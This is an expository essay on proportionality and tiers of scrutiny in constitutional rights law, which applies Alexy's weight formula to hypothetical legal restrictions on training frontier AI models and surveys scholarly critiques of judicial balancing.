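# Proportionality in constitutional rights law as a test for restrictions on AI

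## How courts decide whether a limit on a right is justified

Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and many other places use a test called proportionality to decide whether a law may limit a constitutional right. Courts in the United States mostly sort laws into classes instead, called tiers of scrutiny, and examine some classes far more strictly than others. Under either method, courts have to deal with laws that limit a right to prevent a harm nobody has yet seen. Suppose a legislature fears a catastrophe that may never come, and forbids companies to train any AI model more capable than today's most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. A developer preparing such a model argues in court that the ban violates its rights. The judges then have to decide what the state must show, and who loses if neither side can prove how large the risk is.

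Courts decide such cases in two steps. They first ask whether there is an interference, meaning a state measure that makes a right harder or impossible to exercise. If a right covers training AI systems, a ban on training would interfere with it, and so, to a lesser degree, would a duty to file safety reports. Courts then ask whether the state can justify the interference, because nearly all rights allow for limits and only an unjustified interference is a violation. Most of the argument in a constitutional case is about this second step. In Canada, the two steps also determine who must prove what. The person who complains must show that a law limits a right. The burden then passes to whoever defends the limit, generally the government, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, an official guide to the case law.

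### The four stages

German courts supplied the model for the proportionality test. In *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, Grimm (2007), a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, traces the test to the late nineteenth century, when Prussian administrative judges used it to restrain the police. The Federal Constitutional Court brought it into constitutional law in the late 1950s. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not mention the test. In 1965 the court derived it from the rule of law and the nature of fundamental rights, but has never explained the derivation in detail.

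The judges begin with the aim of the law, which must be legitimate. In Germany that means only that the constitution does not forbid it. Whether the aim is important enough to justify this particular burden is a matter for later, since the court regards the choice of political goals as the business of the legislature. Hardly any law fails here, and one that set out to prevent an AI catastrophe would not. (Grimm treats the aim as a preliminary and counts three steps after it. Nothing turns on the number.)

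The next requirement is suitability, which means that the measure must help achieve its aim at least to some degree. One of the few laws to fail on this ground was a German hunting law that required everyone who applied for a licence to pass a shooting exam, including people who wanted to hunt only with falcons and would not shoot. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* recounts that the Constitutional Court found the exam did nothing for the proper practice of falconry and struck the requirement down as a limit on the falconers' general freedom of action.

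A developer might similarly argue that a national ban on training achieves nothing because laboratories abroad will carry on. The objection would probably fail at this stage, because even a slight contribution to the aim is enough. It would be stronger if the developer could show that the ban increased the danger by moving the work to less careful laboratories.

A suitable law must also be necessary, meaning that no equally effective measure would burden the right less. The standard example is a 1975 German rule that banned the sale of foods that buyers might confuse with chocolate products. An association that fought unfair competition used the rule against a Mr O., whose company made chocolate-coated puffed rice sweets. According to Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case*, a brief for law students, Mr O. lost in a federal court and then invoked the freedom of occupation before the Constitutional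 Court. The Constitutional Court ruled for him, holding, in Alexy's account, that a duty to label the sweets would protect consumers just as effectively and interfere less with that freedom.

That case was easy because everyone knows what a label does. Petersen (2020) points out in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality* that the German court reads necessity strictly. The milder alternative must be equally effective, and where its effectiveness is in doubt, the court gives the legislature the benefit of the doubt. A developer who attacks a ban on training AI models will propose something milder, such as compulsory testing, better security or a staged release. To win on necessity, the developer would have to persuade the court that these measures would prevent the feared catastrophe as reliably as not building the model. This is harder to show the less anyone knows about the danger,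 so uncertainty favours the state at this stage.

The last step is proportionality in the narrow sense, also called balancing. The gain for the aim must be important enough to justify the burden on the right. Grimm shows why a court cannot stop at necessity by imagining a law that lets the police shoot a person dead if nothing else will prevent the destruction of property. Protecting property is a legitimate aim, and shooting is a suitable means and, by the terms of the law, a necessary one. The law fails only when the judges compare a life with a piece of property. Alexy generalizes this comparison in his Law of Balancing: the more a measure detracts from one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He later turned the rule into a quotient, the weight formula.

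The likelihood of the harm becomes relevant at this stage. According to Grimm, the court considers how deeply the law cuts into the right, how serious the danger is, how likely it is to materialise, and how much protection the law gives. Grimm also warns against weighing whole values against each other. A law usually restricts only part of a right and secures only part of the good it serves, so judges should compare the part of the right that is lost with the part of the good that is gained. For the hypothetical ban, they would compare the loss of one kind of research and business with whatever reduction in risk the ban brings about, rather than weighing "innovation" against "the survival of humanity".

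German judges review the legislature's account of the facts. In its 1979 ruling on codetermination, the system that gives employees seats on company boards, the Constitutional Court said that the legislature may act despite uncertainty about the future but remains subject to review. How closely the court looks depends on the policy area, the availability of reliable facts, and the importance of the interests at stake. Under the most lenient review, it intervenes only if a forecast is evidently wrong. Under intermediate review, it asks whether the forecast is reasonable, and under strict review it examines the substance intensively. The latitude left to the legislature is called its margin of assessment. In a dispute over AI, the criteria would conflict, because the facts are poor, which favours leniency, while the interests are of the highest importance, which favours strictness.

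### Canada and the two European courts

Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms (1982) permits limits on Charter rights only if the state can justify them as reasonable in a free and democratic society. The Supreme Court of Canada turned those words into a test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). David Oakes faced a drug charge under a statute that put the presumption of innocence at stake, because it presumed that anyone who possessed a narcotic intended to traffic in it unless the accused proved otherwise. Chief Justice Dickson found no rational link between possessing a narcotic and presuming an intent to traffic. According to a passage quoted by LawNow, possession of a small quantity does not support an inference of trafficking.

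Canada's Oakes test is similar to the German one. The objective must be pressing and substantial, the limit must be rationally connected to it, the law must impair the right as little as possible, and its benefits must outweigh its harmful effects. Requiring a pressing objective is stricter on paper than the German requirement of a legitimate one, but Grimm found that almost no Canadian law fails at this stage. Most laws that fail do so at minimal impairment, the Canadian counterpart of necessity. There the Canadian court is somewhat more open to alternatives than the German court. An alternative need not match the government's measure exactly if it achieves the objective in a real and substantial manner. The Department of Justice Canada, in guidance current to July 2023, counts only one Supreme Court case, from 2016, in which a measure passed every earlier stage and failed at the final balancing.

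*Oakes* seems to leave little room for uncertain facts, because the government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, normally with cogent and persuasive evidence. Later rulings relaxed this requirement. The government must still produce scientific evidence where it is available, but where that evidence is inconclusive, or does not exist and nobody could develop it, reason and logic may be enough to establish a reasonable apprehension of harm. A Canadian government defending limits on AI would rely heavily on these rulings, but most of them concern tobacco advertising, election spending, obscene material and similar subjects, where the kind of harm was familiar.

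The European Union wrote the test into its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under Article 52(1), any limit on a right must be provided for by law and "respect the essence" of the right (European Union, 2012). The limit must also be proportionate and necessary, and it must genuinely meet an objective of general interest or the need to protect the rights of others. The essence requirement adds to the four stages because a measure that destroyed the core of a right would fail however much good it did.

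Under Article 52(3), a Charter right that also appears in the European Convention on Human Rights has at least the meaning that the Convention gives it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention, also uses proportionality, but it leaves national authorities some discretion, called the "margin of appreciation". This margin is wider where European states disagree and narrower where, for instance, a state restricts political speech.

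### The rights a developer could invoke

How strong a justification the state must give depends partly on which right the developer relies on. In Germany, a developer could most obviously rely on freedom of science (Article 5(3) of the Basic Law), freedom of occupation (Article 12) or property (Article 14).

Germany's constitution protects freedom of science without a limitation clause. The first paragraph of Article 5, as it appears in *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), protects expression and the press, and the second subjects "these rights" to general laws, the protection of young people and personal honour. The third declares that research and teaching shall be free, adding only that teachers owe loyalty to the constitution. German lawyers do not apply the second paragraph's limits to research because, as *Freedom of Scientific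 Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* (Starck, 2006) notes, the Basic Law frames its limits separately for each right. They accept that research can still be limited, but only on grounds found in the constitution itself, which are other people's rights and other values it protects. Starck's examples include privacy, the environment, and life and health.

A legislature that wanted to restrict AI research to keep markets orderly would therefore have trouble, unless it could trace that aim to a constitutional value. A legislature that acts to protect human life already has such a value to rely on, and German law even requires it to protect life against dangers from private parties. The lack of a limitation clause thus rules out restrictions with less important aims, but not those meant to prevent a catastrophe, for which the difficulty is weak evidence. It is an open question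 whether training a commercial model counts as research at all. The Constitutional Court defines research broadly, as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth, but a company that trains a model chiefly to sell access to it will have difficulty showing that it meets this definition.

Freedom of occupation would give such a company a stronger claim. Article 12 lets the legislature regulate how people practise an occupation, and the Constitutional Court set out the limits of that power in its pharmacy ruling of 1958, which also gave the first detailed account of proportionality. Bavaria had refused a licence for a new pharmacy under a law that, in effect, protected existing ones. The court held that ordinary rules about practice need only reasonable grounds of public interest, but that barriers to entry outside applicants' control must be justified by a demonstrable or highly probable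 danger to a public good of the highest importance. No German court has had to decide which standard applies to a ban on frontier training. If a court treated the ban as a barrier to entry of this kind, a speculative danger would probably not justify it. If the court saw it as a rule about how an AI company does its work, the state could defend it much more easily.

Article 14 adds less because it protects what owners already have, such as chips or a finished model, but not the profits they hope to make, and because it leaves the legislature to define the content and limits of property.

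The European Union's Charter protects expression in Article 11, scientific research in Article 13 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. A developer challenging an EU regulation would invoke all three. The freedom to conduct a business fits most closely but offers the weakest protection, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Sky Österreich* (2013) that public authorities may intervene in economic activity in many ways.

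A developer in the United States has fewer rights to invoke. The Constitution does not name a freedom of research or of occupation. The developer can instead rely on the First Amendment, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech or of the press and mentions no exceptions.

### The American tiers

The Supreme Court reads exceptions into the First Amendment all the same, and it uses three tiers to decide when they apply.

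Rational-basis review, the most lenient standard, requires only that a law be rationally related to a legitimate aim. Courts apply it to ordinary economic regulation, which the Supreme Court once reviewed more strictly. In the early twentieth century the Court struck down a series of labour and business laws in the name of freedom of contract, including New York's limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). It abandoned that approach in 1937. The next year, in *United States v. Carolene Products*, it presumed economic laws to be valid, on the reasoning that voters can get rid of bad economic policy themselves. A footnote suggested that closer review might suit laws that touch the specific guarantees of the Bill of Rights, distort the political process or target minorities. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court upheld an Oklahoma law that in effect barred opticians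 from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, even though it conceded that the requirement might be needless and wasteful in many cases.

Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail it. Intermediate scrutiny falls between strict scrutiny and rational basis review. It requires the law to serve an important aim without burdening much more speech than necessary.

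To place a law in a tier, a court first asks whether the law regulates speech or conduct. A safety standard for boilers regulates conduct, so it gets rational-basis review. If the conduct also carries a message, the Court applies intermediate scrutiny, provided that the government's reason for the law is unrelated to the message. It upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft card on that basis in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). If the law regulates speech, the court next asks whether it singles out speech by its content. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, let political signs stand longer than signs that directed people to a church service. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court held that this distinction was content-based and applied strict scrutiny, although nobody had shown that the town meant any harm. Rules that apply regardless of content, such as a limit on the volume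 of concerts in a park, get intermediate scrutiny. A developer therefore has reason to describe its model as speech, and the government has reason to describe it as a product or an industrial process.

Courts apply a separate test to commercial speech, which is mainly advertising. Speech is not commercial merely because it is sold, so a novel is fully protected but a poster advertising it is commercial speech. The leading case, *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), grew out of the energy shortages of the 1970s, when New York's regulator banned electric utilities from advertising that promoted electricity use. The Supreme Court set out a four-part test. The First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. To restrict speech that meets this condition, the government must have a substantial interest, and the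 restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than the interest requires.

New York defended its advertising ban by citing two interests, energy conservation and fair electricity rates. The Court agreed that conservation was a substantial interest and that less advertising would mean less demand. But the ban also prohibited advertisements for efficient devices that would not have raised consumption, and the regulator had not shown that a narrower rule would fail. The Court considered advertising's effect on the fairness of rates highly speculative, and it refused to let so tenuous a link justify the ban.

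### Weighing and classification

Grimm noticed that parts of *Oakes* read rather like *Central Hudson*. The American test has counterparts to legitimate aim, suitability and necessity, but no separate stage for asking whether the gain is worth the burden. Strict and intermediate scrutiny also lack this stage. The Supreme Court did much of the weighing earlier, when it decided which kinds of law deserve suspicion. A German court can leave the hardest comparison until the end, and Grimm reports that the vast majority of laws that fail the proportionality test in Germany fail at balancing.

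When the German Constitutional Court strikes down a statute at the balancing stage, it usually relies on narrower grounds than a direct weighing of liberty against catastrophe. Petersen read every such judgment in the court's official reports and found that more than 85 per cent rested on one of these grounds: the state should have paid compensation, the law pursued its aim inconsistently, the measure fitted its purpose badly, or it hit a small group unusually hard. In 2007, the court considered a statute that required people who trim horses' hooves to qualify as full farriers. The law passed the necessity stage because the court could not rule out that the extra training did some good, but it failed at the balancing stage because the marginal benefit did not outweigh the burden. An AI developer who failed to prove that testing was as safe as a ban could use the same evidence at the balancing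 stage to argue that a ban adds too little safety to justify its burden. This argument would be more likely to succeed than a direct challenge to the state's fear of disaster.

The American developer has to win earlier, at the classification stage, because classification also decides who bears the risk of uncertain facts. Under rational-basis review, the challenger does. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a dispute over cable television, the Supreme Court held that a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that the challenger must refute every conceivable reason for it. For restrictions on commercial speech, the government bears the burden. Under *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), it must show that the harms are real and that the restriction will relieve them to a material degree. Strict scrutiny demands still more of the government. When California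 banned the sale of violent video games to minors, it relied on studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression but could not prove a cause. The Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), although nobody had proved the games harmless. It said that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that ambiguous proof was not enough.

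## Alexy's weight formula applied to an unlikely catastrophe

American courts largely decide who bears the risk of uncertain facts when they choose a tier of scrutiny, while German judges decide much of this at the balancing stage. Robert Alexy, a legal philosopher at the University of Kiel, expressed this balancing as a fraction to answer critics, who have long complained that judges who balance merely follow their intuitions. Judges can argue about each part of the fraction separately. One part stands for the quality of the evidence, so the fraction can be applied to a harm that nobody has yet seen.

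### Rights as principles

Alexy distinguishes rules from principles. A rule, such as a speed limit, requires something definite, and a driver either complies or does not. A principle requires that something be realised "to the greatest extent possible given the legal and factual possibilities". Alexy regards constitutional rights as principles. Freedom of research requires as much free research as possible and the protection of life as much safety as possible, so when the two conflict a court has to decide how far each must give way. The suitability and necessity tests rule out burdens that the state could avoid without setting back its aim, and balancing deals with the burdens that cannot be avoided.

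The German Federal Constitutional Court began to weigh rights against competing interests in 1958. Erich Lüth had called on cinemas and the public to boycott a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the leading antisemitic propaganda film of the Nazi period. A court in Hamburg forbade the boycott call as contrary to public policy under the Civil Code. According to Alexy (2003), in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, a judge who read rights as rules would have asked only whether a call for a boycott is protected expression and whether the provision of the Civil Code applies. If the answer to both was yes, Lüth would lose. The Constitutional Court held that these two steps were not enough. It weighed free expression against the competing interests and ruled in Lüth's favor.

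Such weighing follows the Law of Balancing, under which a more serious interference with a constitutional right needs a more important aim. Alexy later added a second law, under which a more serious interference also needs more certain premises to justify it. He calls the first law substantive and the second epistemic. Under the epistemic law, a state that wants to ban the training of an AI model needs better evidence than one that wants to see the developer's test results.

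### The formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, combined the two laws in what he calls the complete weight formula:

W = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)

The letter i stands for the principle the measure restricts, and j stands for the principle it serves. In a dispute over AI, i might be a developer's freedom of occupation and j the protection of life.

I is the intensity of interference. For the developer, it measures how severely the restriction interferes with the right. For the protection of life, it measures how much that protection would suffer if the state did not impose the restriction. Alexy grades both as light, moderate or serious, with the values 1, 2 and 4. His examples come from tobacco law. The Constitutional Court regarded compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets as a light interference with the producers' freedom of occupation, whereas a total ban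 on tobacco products would be a serious one. Since the health risks of smoking are serious, the warnings score 1/4, and the court called the outcome obvious.

The W on the right-hand side of the equation is abstract weight, which is how important a principle is apart from any particular case. Many constitutional principles have the same abstract weight, so the two values cancel out when those principles conflict. Others have different weights. The right to life, for instance, ranks above the general freedom to do as one likes. Abstract weights take the same values of 1, 2 and 4.

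R is reliability, meaning how well supported the assumptions on each side are. They can be reliable (1), plausible (1/2) or merely not evidently false (1/4). Alexy took the three levels of review in the 1979 codetermination ruling and turned them into these grades for the legislature's forecast itself. At first he applied reliability only to factual assumptions. Borowski reports in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that Alexy later extended it to evaluative ones, such as the judgment that a burden is serious.

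A result above 1 means that the restricted right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. A result below 1 means that the competing principle prevails and the measure may stand. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the legislature free to adopt the measure or not. Borowski stresses that the structure of balancing does not determine who wins a tie. The usual definition of proportionality favors the state, but that is a substantive choice, and a legal system could instead favor the right.

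Each number stands for a statement, such as "this is a serious interference with free expression", and the judge still has to give reasons for that statement. Applying the formula is therefore less mechanical than the numbers can make it look.

### The *Titanic* case

Alexy tests the formula on a dispute in which neither side's interest could be measured. The German satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer who had completed a period of active duty a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 German marks, and the magazine complained to the Constitutional Court. That court had to weigh free expression against the general right of personality, which protects, among other things, a person's honour.

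The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression, mainly because such awards could make the magazine's staff less willing to keep working as they had. So 4 goes in the numerator for both insults.

The first insult was part of a running joke. *Titanic* had given several people a surname "at birth", and had described the country's president, Richard von Weizsäcker, as a "born Citizen". In that context the court saw no serious violation of the officer's honour. The harm was at most moderate, perhaps only light, so the result is 4/2 = 2 or 4/1 = 4. Free expression prevailed, and the magazine did not owe damages for those words.

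The court judged the second insult to be serious, because calling a severely disabled person a cripple is humiliating and disrespectful. The result is 4/4 = 1. On Alexy's reading this is a stalemate, which is why the Constitutional Court said only that it saw no flaw in the lower court's balancing and let the damages stand to that extent. Alexy goes further than the court and calls the second insult an extraordinarily serious violation that reaches the victim's dignity. His view doesn't change the result, because the scale ends at "serious".

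### Three restrictions on AI

No court has applied the formula to restrictions on AI. The following example is hypothetical, and its values are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works.

A legislature fears that frontier models could cause a catastrophe with very many deaths. It considers three measures that interfere with developers' rights to different degrees: a duty to disclose safety tests (light, 1), a licence requirement for training such models (moderate, 2), and a ban on training them (serious, 4). The catastrophe is serious (4). The abstract weights are equal and cancel out. Developers will certainly bear the burden, so reliability on their side is 1, and only the reliability of the state's premises varies. For a ban that rests on plausible evidence, the formula gives 4 / (4 · 1/2) = 2.

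| Restriction | State's premises not evidently false (1/4) | Plausible (1/2) | Reliable (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | 1, stalemate | 1/2, permitted | 1/4, permitted |
| Licence | 2, disproportionate | 1, stalemate | 1/2, permitted |
| Training ban | 4, disproportionate | 2, disproportionate | 1, stalemate |

The weakest evidence supports only the disclosure duty, and plausible evidence also supports a licence. A ban passes only with reliable evidence, and then only because a tie goes to the state. The ban would fail in every column in a legal system that resolved ties in favour of the right-holder.

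The state's premises must support the claim that the restriction would avert the danger, as well as the claim that the danger exists. If the danger were well established but it was doubtful that a national ban would stop others from building the model elsewhere, the premises' reliability would be lower.

The developer and the state would also argue about the grades. A company that is barred from training frontier models but can still train smaller ones has lost part of its business, whereas tobacco producers would have lost all of theirs under a total ban. A court might therefore grade the AI ban as a moderate interference, and the results in the licence row would then apply.

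That row has a counterpart in German case law. The Constitutional Court upheld the prohibition of cannabis although it considered the legislature's factual premises uncertain. It found them "maintainable", which corresponds to plausible. Alexy enters 1/2 for reliability and the highest possible value, 4, for the danger to public health. If the interference with liberty had been serious, the result would have been 2 and the prohibition unconstitutional. Because the court upheld it, he concludes that the interference was at most moderate. He infers this value from the outcome, so the example cannot show whether the outcome was right. He also says that a ban on selling tobacco would be a serious interference, yet he rates a criminal prohibition of cannabis as no more than moderate. The two bans affect different rights, so he does not contradict himself, but under the formula a judge who had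 called the cannabis ban serious would have had to strike it down.

So far the example has given a developer's freedom and other people's lives equal abstract weight. If a court gives life twice the weight, every result in the table halves and each restriction needs evidence one grade weaker. The licence then reaches a stalemate on premises that are not evidently false, and the ban on premises that are plausible. If the court uses the full scale, giving life 4 and freedom of occupation 1, the ban reaches a stalemate even on the weakest evidence, because the fourfold weight cancels the fourfold discount for weak evidence. A state that persuades the court to rank life this highly therefore needs little evidence about AI.

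A developer could reply by invoking both freedom of research and freedom of occupation against the ban. Borowski explains that Alexy's extended formula adds up the weights of principles on the same side, so the total would be 4 + 4 = 8. With equal abstract weights, the ban would then score 2 even on reliable evidence. The state could answer by adding principles of its own, such as national security. Adding makes sense only where the principles protect different things, because otherwise the same loss counts twice.

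### The ceiling

Every number in the table stays the same whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or everyone alive. "Serious" is the highest grade, so both get a 4.

Expected-value reasoning multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. By this method, a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a thousand people amounts to ten expected deaths, while a 1 per cent chance of one that kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million.

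A ceiling on the weight given to a harm has some merit. Expected value has no ceiling, so a one-in-a-billion chance that some project kills everyone still counts as eight expected deaths. Anyone who could describe a large enough disaster could then justify restricting almost anything developers do. But a court that gives the end of humanity the same grade as a large industrial accident ignores a difference that most people would think highly relevant to how much freedom may be given up to prevent each.

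Alexy's finer scale, which might seem to solve this problem, divides each of the three grades into three again. This yields nine classes, from very light to very serious, with values that double from 1 to 256. He prefers doubling to a plain count from 1 to 9 because he thinks the force of a right grows more than proportionally as interference with it becomes more serious. His example is a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub in the street. With doubled values, freedom outweighs the reason for the punishment by 256 to 1. If judges counted from 1 to 9 and subtracted, freedom would lead by only 8.

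The nine-step scale hardly reflects how much very large disasters differ in size. A court could put a thousand deaths at 64, the lowest of the serious classes, and extinction at 256. Extinction would then have four times the value but eight million times the deaths. A scale that doubles at each step would have to put extinction about 23 steps above the first disaster to match the difference in deaths. Alexy rules out such a fine scale. Dividing the nine classes again would produce labels such as "seriously slightly moderate", and a judge cannot justify a classification that nobody understands.

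The finer scale also changes the results for lesser restrictions. Suppose a court puts the training ban at 64 and extinction at 256, and the state's premises are merely not evidently false. The formula gives 64 / (256 · 1/4) = 1, a stalemate, so the ban may stand. On the three-step scale, the same ban with the same evidence exceeded the limit by a factor of four. The finer scale lets the court rank extinction two steps above a ban it still considers serious, which offsets the formula's largest discount for weak evidence.

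Alexy remarks that judges could also refine the grades of reliability. If these too had nine steps, from 1 down to 1/256, the weakest evidence would reduce even extinction to a value of 1, which could justify only the most trivial restriction. The ban would still need a reliability of 1/4, but that value is the lower end of reliable evidence on the nine-step scale and the weakest evidence that counts at all on the three-step scale. Whether thin evidence is enough for the state to ban training would therefore depend on how many grades of evidence a court recognised.

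### Where probability belongs

The formula has no term for probability. Probability is different from reliability, though reliability seems the obvious place to include it. Suppose years of careful study had established that a type of training run has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The catastrophe would be unlikely, but the evidence would be excellent. A vague suspicion that disaster is almost certain would combine a high probability with poor evidence. A judge who graded the careful study as unreliable because it found a low probability would be treating good evidence as bad.

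Ignoring the probability does not work either. If the catastrophe is scored 4 and reliability 1, the formula gives a stalemate on the training ban, just as it would if the catastrophe were certain.

A judge could instead multiply the harm by its probability, as in a calculation of expected value. The ceiling then produces absurd results, because the harm can never exceed 4 while the probability can shrink without limit. A catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance would have a value of 0.04, and even the disclosure duty would score 1/0.04 = 25, so a legislature could not require a safety report to guard against a well-established 1 per cent chance of extinction. Disclosure would become permissible only at a probability of 25 per cent, a licence at 50 per cent and a ban at 100 per cent.

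It makes more sense to include probability in the intensity of interference. Alexy defines the value on the state's side by what would happen to the competing principle if the state held back, and the first effect on people's lives would be exposure to a risk. A judge can grade that exposure by its size and probability together, and use reliability only for how well supported the estimate is. A 1 per cent chance of a thousand deaths might be moderate, whereas a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death would still be serious. The scale's ceiling is then less of a problem, because a low probability moves smaller disasters down from the top grade while the largest remain there. This reading also agrees with the rule German courts apply to dangerous technology, that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify action.

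A catastrophe that has never happened is still hard to weigh, because there may be no sound estimate of its likelihood to grade. The judge would then have to guess the likelihood and also discount the guess as unreliable. The state's lawyers could fairly object that this counts the same ignorance against them twice.

### Objections to balancing

Many critics reject balancing altogether because, they say, rights and public interests have no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court wrote in *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988) that balancing is like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (Petersen, 2013) calls this remark a famous dictum.

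Alexy agrees that an insult and an order to pay damages have nothing in common as such, but he replies that judges compare how important each is from the point of view of the constitution. Judges may disagree about the answer, but they are answering the same question, and a simple scale of light, moderate and serious is enough to express their answers. This explains how judges can rank such different things. The *Titanic* case needed only a ranking. Any set of rising numbers would have produced the same result, because neither evidence nor abstract weight played a part.

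A ranking is not enough for the AI example, because the distances between the grades matter when a judge discounts a catastrophe for weak evidence and compares the result with the burden of a licence. If light, moderate and serious had the values 1, 5 and 8, a catastrophe backed by plausible evidence would count as 4, and the licence, at 5, would be disproportionate instead of producing a stalemate. Nothing in the constitution favours one set of numbers over the other. Riehm objects that the way Alexy forms the scale is not transparent, and Borowski (2013), replying to Petersen in *On Apples and Oranges*, discusses whether its three grades merely rank or actually measure. The problem is worst when evidence is uncertain, which is when a court dealing with AI would most want to use the formula.

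The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different worry. According to Alexy, Habermas held that balancing reduces rights to goals and policies that compete with all others, so the "fire wall" protecting them collapses. Habermas also argued that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or follow customary rankings without reflection. In his view, a court that weighs values can at best reach a result that suits its society's way of life, and it no longer decides whether anyone is right or wrong.

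Alexy answers that the Constitutional Court gave reasons in *Titanic* for finding one insult humiliating and the other part of a joke. Anyone could contest those reasons, which would make no sense if the court had chosen arbitrarily. He admits that the standards for these judgments do not come from the Law of Balancing itself. He also denies that balancing has stripped rights of their protection. An interference with a right is disproportionate unless omitting it would cause an interference at least as intense with another principle, so the state cannot sacrifice a right for a small gain.

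This is a good answer for ordinary conflicts. It is weaker when the feared harm is a catastrophe, because a catastrophe is always at least as serious as the restriction meant to prevent it. The restriction therefore always satisfies the substantive law of balancing. Only the demand for evidence still protects the right, and a court that took that demand lightly would be doing what Habermas feared.

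Tsakyrakis (2009), in *Proportionality*, calls the test a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. He worries that judges who focus on how intensive or far-reaching an interference is lose sight of whether it is right or wrong, so that rights lose the force that makes them rights. The legal scholar Kai Möller similarly argues that a principle calls for the morally correct degree of protection, which only moral argument can determine. Alexy accepts that judges need moral argument. Whether calling someone a cripple is humiliating is a moral question that they must answer before they can apply the formula. In his view the formula structures moral argument and does not replace it. He adds that a serious interference for a trivial reason could not be correct on any account, so correctness itself depends on balancing. This reply answers Möller's criticism better than Tsakyrakis's, because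 some moral claims reject weighing altogether. A weight of 4, for example, would not express the view that the state may never suppress true scientific findings, however dangerous.

Ralf Poscher, a German scholar of public law, asks why rights should demand optimisation. Courts could instead forbid only gross disproportion, or guarantee a minimum of each right and leave the rest to politics. Alexy replies that a ban on gross disproportion is still balancing, with more discretion for the legislature. The guaranteed minimum is a real alternative, but it would let the state impose a serious burden for a reason of little importance as long as the minimum remained intact, which he considers indefensible. Under such a rule, an AI developer who could still do some research and run some business might have no complaint against a training ban, however poor the evidence for the ban. The two scholars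 have argued over the nature of principles for years. According to *Now out* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's announcement of a book reconstructing the debate, Alexy now says that principles express an "ideal ought", though he first defined them as requirements to optimise.

### One limit or two

David Duarte, a legal theorist in Lisbon, accepts both laws of balancing but thinks the formula misstates them. In *Una vez más*, Duarte (2026) reads each law as a separate limit. The gains from a measure must at least equal the losses it causes, and the certainty of its premises must be at least as great as those losses. A measure that fails either requirement is disproportionate. Alexy's formula instead multiplies the factors together, so a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another.

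Duarte gives an example on the nine-step scale in which the two methods give different results. A law causes losses of 64 to one norm and brings gains of 64 to another. The norm that gains has an abstract weight of 128, against 32 for the norm that loses. The premises on both sides have a reliability of only 1/16. In Alexy's fraction the equal reliabilities cancel out, and the law passes because the favoured norm has four times the abstract weight. On Duarte's method the gains match the losses, but the law fails because a certainty of 16 is far below the 64 that the losses require.

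Duarte's method gives the same results as the table for the three restrictions on AI, provided that a court uses three steps and equal abstract weights. The methods diverge once the court gives life extra weight. Duarte leaves out abstract weight, which neither law mentions, and calls it a moral parasite. He would say that a judge's rating of the gain should already reflect any lives at stake. On this view, a court that calls the deaths serious and then doubles the weight of life counts the same consideration twice. In *Abstract Weight Revisited*, García-Yzaguirre defends abstract weight as a priority between two principles that holds unless there is reason to set it aside and does not depend on how severely a particular measure affects either principle.

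The methods also give different results for extinction risks. On the nine-step scale, Alexy's formula allowed a ban on even the weakest evidence because the stakes were so high. Under Duarte's evidence limit the stakes are irrelevant, since it compares certainty only with the burden on the right. The wording of the epistemic law supports him, since it also mentions only the interference and the certainty of its premises. Developers would welcome this result, but it is hard to accept in full, because a legislature would need the same certainty to close a laboratory that might kill ten people as to close one that might kill ten million.

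Because nobody can measure losses or certainty exactly, Duarte suggests that a court could show restraint by intervening only when the ratio falls below 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on how lenient its review is. A training ban based on plausible evidence has a certainty of 2 against a loss of 4, a ratio of 1/2. It would fail under the strictest review and survive under any other, so the outcome would depend on the margin of assessment.

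Moreso (2026), in *Balancing in Lisboa School*, sees Duarte's proposal as an extension of Alexy's approach with one correction, and so as less of a break than it appears. According to Moniz Lopes's introduction to the debate, Jorge Silva Sampaio objects that Duarte's precise numerical scales fully revive the problem of the line and the rock.

### The formula and the German court

Alexy also meant the formula to describe what the Constitutional Court does. In his 2020 study of the court's judgments, Petersen found it only partly accurate. It describes disputes between private parties well, such as *Lüth* and *Titanic*, as well as rulings that uphold a law, such as those on tobacco warnings and cannabis. But when the court strikes down a statute at the balancing stage, it usually relies on the narrower grounds already mentioned. In the few cases where it found that the public purpose weighed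 too little, nearly all about criminal law or procedure, it corrected the law at the margins and left its main purpose alone.

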